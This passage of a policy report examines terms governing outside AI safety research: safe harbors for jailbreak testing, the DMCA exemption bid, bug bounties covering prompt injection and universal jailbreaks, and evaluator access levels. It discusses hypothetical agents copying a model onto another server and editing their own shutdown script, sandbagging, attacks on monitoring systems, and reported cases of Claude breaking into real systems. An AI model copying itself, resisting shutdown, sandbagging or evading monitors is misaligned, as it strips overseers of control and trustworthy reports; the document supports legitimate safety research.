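Enforcement is uneven. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's as often lax, and many jailbreak studies have appeared without any reported penalty. But even a small risk of losing an account can deter a researcher who needs it for her other work. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard that people chose milder topics than they would have liked, or shared their results only with close contacts. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they spoke only to people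 who had decided to do such research and so missed anyone the terms had deterred completely.

### Models that need no account

The researcher can avoid nearly all of this by using an open-weight model. She downloads the weights and runs them on her own machines, where the developer can't see her prompts or cut her off. She can train the model further to remove its refusals, and she can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. Much of the early red-teaming research used Meta's Llama 2 for these reasons, according to Longpre and colleagues.

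Open weights still come with a licence. Llama 2's licence ends if the user files an intellectual property lawsuit over the model's outputs. Meta also reserved the right to withdraw a researcher's permission to use the model, though that wouldn't stop the software from running. Hacking law still applies if a researcher's agent reaches someone else's machine.

The main drawback is that she would be testing a different model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a finding about Qwen doesn't show what Claude or GPT would do. She would also learn nothing about the filters and monitoring that a company puts around its own model, which help determine how dangerous the product is. Researchers may therefore neglect the most widely used models in favour of those that are easiest to study.

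### The proposal for two safe harbors

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers in AI, security and law, proposed that companies remove the threat of penalties. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter published with the proposal.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None had a legal safe harbor that clearly covered research beyond security vulnerabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere offered partial protection. Cohere allowed users to attack its model if they immediately reported any output that broke the rules, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which greatly weakened their promises. Only OpenAI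 and Anthropic explained in detail how they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have any appeals process.

The proposal has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbor like those for security research, extended to cover research into any behaviour the usage policy prohibits. The company should not be the only judge of good faith.

Under a technical safe harbor, the company also promises not to suspend or block such researchers. A company that made only the legal promise could not sue a researcher for a jailbreak, but it could still close her account.

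In return, researchers must obey the law and follow the company's disclosure policy, including its rules on when to report a flaw and how long to wait before publishing. According to a summary on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, they must also protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. Researchers who break these conditions lose the protection.

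Most of these duties would be easy to meet in the replication test, because it involves no users and nobody's data. But the proposal dates from early 2024, and the research behind it mostly concerned models producing harmful text and images. A company that promised to protect replication tests would probably want further conditions, such as isolated machines and a way to stop the agent. Those conditions are closer to a penetration tester's rules of engagement.

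### What has changed since

In January 2024, in response to an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, though they found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI's current ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is hard to reconcile with the safe harbor, because an academic who tests a model's safety without an invitation fits the wording of both. The ban is probably older than November 2026, since OpenAI's list of changes for that month doesn't include it.

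In December 2024, Google added its exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the rest of the update as simpler language with no new policies. Google also now has an appeal process, which the 2024 survey had not found.

Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages now include one on exceptions to the usage policy and another on warnings and appeals. Here too, the survey had found no appeal process. SpaceXSI, which was not in the survey, has become stricter. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* let people circumvent safeguards with the company's "official blessing", but the current one requires written consent.

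A banned researcher therefore has a better chance of getting her account back than in 2024. But apart from their bounty programmes, none of these companies promises in advance to let a stranger jailbreak its model for research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), by six of the 23 researchers, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, although many had pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

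Davidson and colleagues have proposed a standard "Research Use" addendum that companies would attach to their terms. It would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under suitable ethical oversight. They would model it on the licences universities already use for commercial software and datasets. This arrangement would suit a researcher at a university with an ethics board better than an independent researcher.

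### The copyright rulemaking

Researchers have also sought the US government's protection through copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Software is copyrighted, so the section can apply to people who break into software to study it. A company can sue over a violation, and a wilful violation for profit can be a crime.

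Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from the ban on circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Security researchers already have one. In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to protect people who investigate bias in generative AI. By the time the Office decided, the request covered research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems more generally. Supporters feared that a company might treat a jailbreak as circumvention.

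The U.S. Copyright Office recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence favours it, according to its final rule (2024). In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption that AI researchers had sought. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she acknowledged the importance of trustworthy AI, but found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, had supported an exemption similar to the one for security research. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of Perlmutter's recommendations (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published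 in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

Perlmutter's reasoning fits the facts fairly well. A company can suspend a researcher because it controls its own service, and it could do so even if section 1201 didn't exist. An exemption would have removed one ground for a lawsuit, but companies could still have closed researchers' accounts just as easily.

But the refusal left researchers without a clear answer. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that it was not a ruling against the research. Without an exemption, a researcher sued by a company under section 1201 could cite Perlmutter's reasoning, but a court would still have to decide whether her method of getting past a safeguard counted as circumvention. Researchers can ask again in the next round, due in 2027.

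### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a private alternative called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. HackerOne had asked the Justice Department how the department's policy on good-faith security research applied to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

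A company that adopts HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recognises good-faith AI research as authorised. It promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and agrees to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over the authorised work. The protection covers probing how a model behaves, looking for unintended outputs, getting past safety measures and testing robustness. It would therefore cover jailbreaks, which the older safe harbor for security research did not clearly cover.

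The good-faith conditions follow those of the older version. The safe harbor applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. If a programme covers a company's website but not its model, adopting the safe harbor doesn't open the model to researchers.

HackerOne cites several proposals that its text follows, including *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), a policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the 23 researchers. In the memo's terms, the text is mainly a legal safe harbor. Its "limited exemptions" from the terms of service might stop a company from suspending someone for an authorised jailbreak, but neither the announcement nor the explanation for customers includes an explicit promise to keep accounts open.

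Neither document names a frontier developer that has adopted it. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but being a customer doesn't commit a company to this text. Companies get the older version by default but have to opt in to the AI version. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment, and it wrote that both have controlled outside research more tightly. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, protects testing done "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A researcher who wants to measure how often a model replicates may not have a single vulnerability to report.

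Companies that adopt the safe harbor display a badge on their HackerOne page, so the researcher can check before she starts.

### Could attackers pose as researchers?

A company might reasonably worry that criminals would use a safe harbor as cover. Someone who wants help with a real attack can claim to be doing research, and so can a rival that wants to train its own model on the company's outputs. The company may be unable to tell from its logs whether a jailbreak came from a researcher or from someone with these aims.

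Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection should depend on what people do, whoever they are. They borrow the argument from an earlier proposal for research on social media. An attacker who claims the safe harbor must later show that he avoided harm, respected privacy and reported what he found. He can't do that if he used the results to rob someone, so the safe harbor doesn't help him. The present rules mostly discourage honest people, since terms of service don't stop criminals.

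This is a good answer for the promise not to sue, because a court looks at the evidence after the event, when it is usually clear whether a person reported a flaw or exploited it. But it works poorly for the promise not to suspend. If a model is helping someone write an attack, the company has to decide quickly whether to cut that person off, because the damage may be done before anyone can prove bad faith.

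Rivals are a somewhat different problem, because they use the outputs on their own computers. OpenAI's current policy is already based on conduct, since it permits evaluation but forbids anyone to use the outputs to train a substitute for OpenAI's models. OpenAI may struggle to detect violations, but a separate ban on safety testing doesn't make them easier to detect, because a rival can collect useful outputs by asking ordinary questions.

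Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register before testing, so that a company can decide quickly how to handle a flagged account. The researcher would give her name, her institution, proof of affiliation, the key that identifies her account, her topic, her timetable and the rules she expects to break. If the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account at once if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether the institution was recognised, whether the violations matched the plan and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure policy. If still concerned, they could suspend the account and contact her institution or supervisor.

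Registration would catch most casual impostors. A criminal could still steal a researcher's key, but would have to follow her plan to avoid notice. The replication test suits this arrangement because the researcher can describe the target machines beforehand and the company can check whether the agent stays on them. Anthropic already does something similar when it vets users for its Cyber Verification Program.

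Longpre and colleagues would accept nonprofits with a record of trusted research as well as universities, but a hobbyist without a recognised institution would still struggle to qualify. Accreditation causes the same problem in the British plans for hacking law. Registration also tells the company what a critic is about to test, and a company that disliked the project could find a reason to refuse. They therefore suggest that universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve the researchers instead, and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to data from Meta's social networks. Longpre and colleagues concede that the system's independence would be severely limited if companies picked only a few approving bodies.

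The last safeguard is an appeal after suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria and decides within a fixed time, such as 30 days. This carries little risk for the company, since the account can stay closed during the appeal. The wait is harder on the researcher. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. For a researcher testing Opus 4.5, a 30-day wait would have taken up about 40% of the time it was Anthropic's latest Opus model.

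## Do AI bug bounties cover dangerous autonomous behaviour?

The products and faults that a bug bounty covers (its scope) determine whether a researcher gets paid and often whether she had permission to test. OpenAI, for instance, bans "unsolicited safety testing", but a researcher can reasonably argue that OpenAI solicited her test if its bounty programme covers the kind of fault she was testing for.

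Suppose the researcher with two servers runs the third version of her experiment. She gives an agent a harmless maintenance task, and in 3 of 300 runs it copies a model onto the second server, though nobody told it to and there was no attacker. In another run, it edits the script meant to shut it down. None of the bug bounties at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft clearly covers either finding, though OpenAI's comes close.

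### What a company buys with a bounty

Anthropic runs a public bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code, under a policy from May 2026. A report must include steps to reproduce the flaw and a working proof of concept showing that someone could exploit it. If two people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn one bounty.

Such rules suit ordinary security flaws. An engineer can follow the steps, see the flaw, repair it and check that the demonstration no longer works. The engineer can also tell fairly easily whether two reports describe the same flaw.

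Anthropic also asks researchers not to tell anyone else that a vulnerability even exists until it gives them written permission. The policy sets no deadline for giving that permission, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Researchers give Anthropic full rights to use their reports to fix the problem, including by sharing them with third parties. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to sue anyone who, in its sole judgement, acted in good faith.

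OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, excluded the behaviour of its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI as saying that model safety issues "do not fit well" in such a programme, because investigating them takes a lot of specialist research. OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

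On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade its account controls, such as getting around a ban. It also has three categories for agents.

One category is third-party prompt injection, where an attacker's hidden instructions make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak the victim's data. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI applies that threshold only to this category, although ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* suggests it applies more widely.

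The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If a hidden instruction worked one time in ten and 1,000 agents read it, the attacker would still hijack about 100 of them.

Another category covers an agent that performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The last category covers any other potentially harmful action by an agent, as long as the report shows "plausible and material harm". OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention an attacker in either category, so an agent that copies a model onto another server, or sabotages its own shutdown, seems to fit the last one.

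The programme's detailed rules are narrower. According to ITPro, a report must concern a design or implementation problem that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps for dealing with it. OpenAI says it pays for "bug fixes" and can't reward "requests for general product improvements". The researcher's experiment involved no attacker, and she can only suggest training the model to behave better, which sounds a lot like a general improvement. OpenAI also considers faults outside its categories case by case, but still asks for "discrete remediation steps".

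She could try to rewrite the finding around an attacker, for example by showing that text on a web page triggers the copying. Her report would then belong in the prompt injection category, where the attack would have to work in at least half her runs instead of 1%. It would also be a different finding, because she wanted to know what the agent does when nobody is trying to corrupt it.

A real self-exfiltration would be easier to report, because a GPT model that copied its own weights out of OpenAI's servers would expose proprietary information and reveal a serious security hole. But her agent copied an open-weight model as a stand-in, so OpenAI lost nothing.

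Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for particular kinds. Researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims and must not put real accounts at risk. If they test agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, they must also obey the terms of whoever runs that software. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme otherwise follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty and that the top reward is $7,500. To earn that reward, a researcher must submit a severe, consistently reproducible problem with clear recommended steps, and OpenAI still decides the amount.

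*OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* (Quinn) reports that the safety programme paid two rewards in its first few days, averaging $500. The security bounty had averaged about $591 over the previous three months, so typical payments were similar even though the security maximum was $100,000. The gap has probably widened since November, when OpenAI raised its security rewards. An exceptional security finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses, about 23 times the top safety reward at launch. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions no increase for safety reports. A skilled hunter who can do both kinds of work now has a strong reason to look for security flaws.

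### What the other companies pay for

Anthropic excludes "model content and responses" from its public bounty. It asks researchers to email safety concerns to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate them, but its policy does not promise payment for these reports. It is also unclear whether the policy's promise not to sue and its confidentiality requirement apply to them, because both terms concern vulnerabilities.

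In July 2026 Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. Fable 5's filters are meant to block work on "self-spreading mechanisms" for malware, among other things. The programme therefore covers a researcher who tricks Fable 5 into building a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but not one who finds a Claude agent copying itself without being tricked, though the second finding may well be more worrying.

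Google launched its AI bug bounty in October 2025. The top reward is $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, and that Google encourages people to report them anyway but doesn't think a reward programme is the right place for them. An agent that resists shutdown is clearly an alignment issue, so the bounty would not cover it.

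Google pays for reports of "rogue actions", by which it means an attacker using the AI to change someone's account or data, not the AI acting on its own. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30k* gives the example of a poisoned calendar event that could open a victim's smart shutters and turn off the lights.

Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistants pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws and $5,000 for moderate ones, SecurityWeek reports. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for prompt injection that affects only the person doing it, so a researcher who tests prompt injection on her own machines would usually get nothing. It also reserves the right to respond to anything on its networks that looks malicious. Microsoft tells people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If the OpenAI model inside Copilot caused the misbehaviour, she would have to report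 it to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and meet its attacker requirement.

The private campaigns on biological risk pay more for a much narrower result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single "universal" jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, each in a fresh chat and without setting off moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. Participants had to apply.

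Anthropic began similar work in 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* explains that a jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on a set number of harmful questions. By May 2025 the top reward was $25,000. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants attacked filters that the company had not yet released, and entry was by invitation so that staff could answer submissions quickly.

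| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Would it accept a report of unprompted copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 at launch | Possibly, but the rules require an attacker and a fix |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No maximum in the policy | No, but she can email it |
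| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Jailbreaks useful for cyberattacks | None announced | No |
| Google, AI bounty | Harm that an attacker causes through Google's AI | $30,000 | No, but she can report it unpaid |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security flaws in Copilot products | $30,000 | Probably not |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, biology campaigns | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | No |

### Why the finding fits badly

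The companies' reluctance isn't just stinginess. Three copies in 300 runs suggests a rate of about 1%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If it is 1% and an engineer at the company repeats the test 20 times, the chance of seeing nothing is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

and the engineer will probably close the report as impossible to reproduce. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, the company needs about 300 runs. If each run takes an hour, that is 300 hours of machine time to check one report. Yet a 1% rate matters a great deal in a product with many users, since an agent that did this in 1% of a million similar tasks would do it 10,000 times.

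As in any propensity test, the result also depends on her scenario. Someone looking for a jailbreak is supposed to push the model as hard as possible, but in her experiment, pushing the model spoils the evidence of what it tends to do. The company and the researcher could argue for weeks about the wording of the prompt, and both might be partly right.

A bug bounty could cover dangerous autonomous behaviour even though it is harder to fix than a hole in a website. A tendency to copy models or avoid shutdown comes from training, and retraining may reduce it in one setting and leave it in others. Google already pays for reports of roughly similar problems. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a useful feature, so the answer is usually to add protections and leave the feature on. A company could respond to the researcher's report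 in the same way, for instance by blocking its agents from copying large model files unless a user approves.

Finally, her agent may have crossed no security boundary. She owned both servers, and the agent had permission to edit the shutdown script. From a security engineer's point of view, nothing went wrong. The edit is alarming because the agent made it to avoid being switched off, and a standard proof of concept doesn't establish that reason.

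Anthropic's proposed draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks shows how much this work assumes an attacker. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors begin with "capability gain", meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and stop scoring if the gain is zero. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it now rates zero because every scanner detects it, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. This is a sensible way to measure misuse, but an agent that copies itself unprompted gives no attacker anything, so it would rate zero, if the scale could rate it at all.

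### Should companies pay for it anyway?

The best reason to pay bounties for reports of dangerous autonomous behaviour is that they would attract more testers, and rare behaviour takes many runs to find. SecurityWeek reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. An effort on that scale, aimed at unprompted behaviour, might find problems that a small team of invited evaluators would miss.

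It would also give people a clear place to send what they find. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed six cases of misaligned behaviour by its models and began setting up a process for reporting safety issues internally. So OpenAI treats such behaviour as worth recording when its own staff see it, but an outsider who sees the same thing has to guess whether it counts as a bug.

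Confusion about how serious a reported flaw is can cause major disruption. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic started its jailbreak programme and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. People agree even less about how serious it is when a model resists shutdown in a test, so a report of that could cause at least as much confusion.

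However, bounties pay for examples of dangerous behaviour, which makes them a poor way to measure how often a model behaves dangerously. Suppose a model copies itself in 1% of runs whatever the scenario, and a bounty hunter tries 100 scenarios ten times each. There is about a one in three chance that the model will copy itself at least twice in one or more of those scenarios. If the hunter reports only one such scenario, the model will appear to copy itself at least 20% of the time. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people naturally write up the experiment that worked. A company could demand the records of every run and repeat the test itself, but that adds to the work of checking.

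Companies already struggle to sort valid bug reports from invalid ones. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic closes AI-written reports that contain false or purely theoretical flaws, and requires a working demonstration. This requirement is a good filter for security flaws because a demonstration either works or doesn't. It would be a much worse filter for agent behaviour, because a genuine behaviour may appear in only one of 100 attempts and a transcript is easy to fake.

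Accepting a bounty could also prevent a researcher from publishing her findings. Researchers can usually accept a delay in publishing an ordinary vulnerability because the company will fix it, and secrecy will then be unnecessary. But a company may never fix a dangerous tendency that it doesn't know how to train out of a model. Under a rule like Anthropic's, which requires written confirmation before publication, a researcher who took the money could have to wait indefinitely while the public used the model. The terms of any bounty for this kind of finding should therefore set a date after which she can publish, even if the company hasn't solved the problem.

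An open bounty that pays for each report of autonomous misbehaviour would probably produce many staged scenarios and little knowledge. The biology campaigns are a better template, because the company decides in advance what counts as success. For self-replication, the company could supply a standard set of machines and tasks, forbid any prompt that mentions copying or survival, and have its own staff run each entry several hundred times. That would deal with the selective reporting, and the company could limit the number of entries to what it can check.

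A bounty for dangerous autonomous behaviour would still pay only people who found something. A careful researcher who ran 3,000 trials in which the model never copied itself would earn nothing, even though the result is useful. OpenAI says that its payments to invited assessors don't depend on the result, and the same principle should apply here. A company that wants to know how often its agents misbehave should pay outsiders for doing the test properly, under a contract that lets them publish whatever they find. In the meantime, it could extend its bounty's legal protections to such tests, even without offering a reward. That permission may matter more than a $7,500 reward to a researcher who risks losing her account.

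## What terms do invited evaluators work under?

An invited evaluator tests a model under an agreement with its developer, so she doesn't have to worry that the company will close her account for it. But the company decides which version of the model she gets, what else she may see and how long she has, which limits what she can find out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened these terms since September 2026, Anthropic considerably further.

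### What the agreement covers

While training a model, a company saves copies of it, called checkpoints. Evaluators may get the final checkpoint, some earlier ones, or a model the company uses only internally. They may also get a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests.

The agreement also covers the evaluator's access to information, such as the company's own test results, the design of its safeguards and its training data. An evaluator who doesn't know what the company has already tested may spend her time repeating its work.

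Invited evaluators may have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the long end of the range they describe, evaluators get more than 20 working days. A week is enough to run existing tests, but if an agent does something odd on the third day, the evaluator has little chance to design a new test for that behaviour and run it a few hundred times.

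OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. A company's suggestions about what to test can be useful because it often knows where its own testing is weakest, but it can also use them to keep evaluators busy on subjects where it expects to do well.

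Some evaluators accept a fee from the company, while others, including METR and Transluce, accept only free computing or use of the models. It is less clear who may end the work. Transluce has published fairly detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI, but they include nothing about ending it early. OpenAI could probably end the pilot in practice, because it controls the devices and the workspace. It also approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access.

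The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. These include enough technical access to assess the property being evaluated. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each combines a degree of access to the model with a degree of information about it.

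An evaluator may want to know whether an agent will edit a script that is about to shut it down. At AL1 she has black-box access, so she can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, but she gets minimal information about the model. She can only run the scenario repeatedly and watch for an edit. If the agent edits the script in 1% of runs and she has time for only 50, there is about a 60% chance that she sees no edit and reports that the agent behaved well.

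AL2 adds substantial information and grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator may get log-probabilities, which she can use to work out how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. She can pause a run just after the agent reads the script and check how likely the model is to open the file for editing. She could then detect a 1% tendency in a handful of runs, even if the agent never makes the edit. The figure would be rough, because the agent might reach the same edit by other routes. She may also see some of the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and look for signs that the model has recognised the test.

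At AL3 the evaluator has white-box access, so she can examine all the model's internals and train it further, and she gets comprehensive information. If the agent fails a replication task and she suspects sandbagging, she can train it briefly on similar tasks. If its score rises sharply after so little training, the model probably already had the ability. She might also find an explanation for the edited script in the records of the original training, for example that the company had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks regardless of how it did so.

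Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. They match these levels to the EU code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own reading of the code, and they expect the standards to change.

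AL1 seems too low for testing dangerous autonomous behaviour, even for many routine releases. The behaviour may be rare, and a model may hide it when it detects a test. Black-box testing handles both problems poorly.

### Evaluators as a security risk

Companies have a fair reason to hesitate, because anything they show an evaluator could leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out a secret such as the model's size, and that a malicious one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Someone who reviews several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think ordinary precautions can deal with most of the risk.

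The fullest treatment of this worry is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including AI company staff, evaluators and security specialists. Google, which supported the project, has an interest as a developer in where the limits are set, but the participants also included Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research.

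Hurel and colleagues' main tool is a matrix that gives a rough severity rating to each of seven risks under each of six types of access. The types of access range from querying the model to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The risks are: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists when it should have ended. A company that plans to give evaluators a certain type of access can look up the main risks and choose precautions to match. Hurel and colleagues sort the precautions into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

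The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some risks may not have been publicly identified. But the approach is sensible because it replaces a general fear of outsiders with specific problems that can be fixed. For instance, a company can keep old accounts from being used by setting them to expire when the test ends.

In August 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It sorts its information about AI companies into six levels of confidentiality, so that only a few of its staff can see the most sensitive material (METR, 2026).

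In tests of self-exfiltration, the agent itself may try to steal the weights, so a cautious company would put a dummy file in their place.

The simplest security precaution is to have evaluators work on the company's premises and devices, so the company doesn't have to send secret material to a small nonprofit's servers. Embedding evaluators this way gives them more access while addressing some of the security concerns.

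### From pre-release tests to embedded evaluators

METR first evaluated frontier models in partnership with their developers in March 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. METR lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three, on Chinese models, without any company's involvement.

Apollo Research argues that tests just before release come too late to catch problems like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. It also objects that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. For example, a company may monitor only some of the places where it uses a model, and no test of the model would reveal that.

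METR had already begun to look at companies as well as models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. Around the same time, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and someone from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October.

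Outside review can help even before the evaluators see anything. By July Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August found a set that their first search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

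Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов's (2026) article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories.

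### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed

In response to Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give embedded evaluators employee-level access.

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Each gives one organisation access to what OpenAI thinks a particular assessment needs:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see |
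|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts |
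| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for METR, under which OpenAI selects the training run and METR sets its own priorities within it. This division is reasonable as long as the run is representative. OpenAI chose its largest run, so it is hard to argue that the company picked an easy case.

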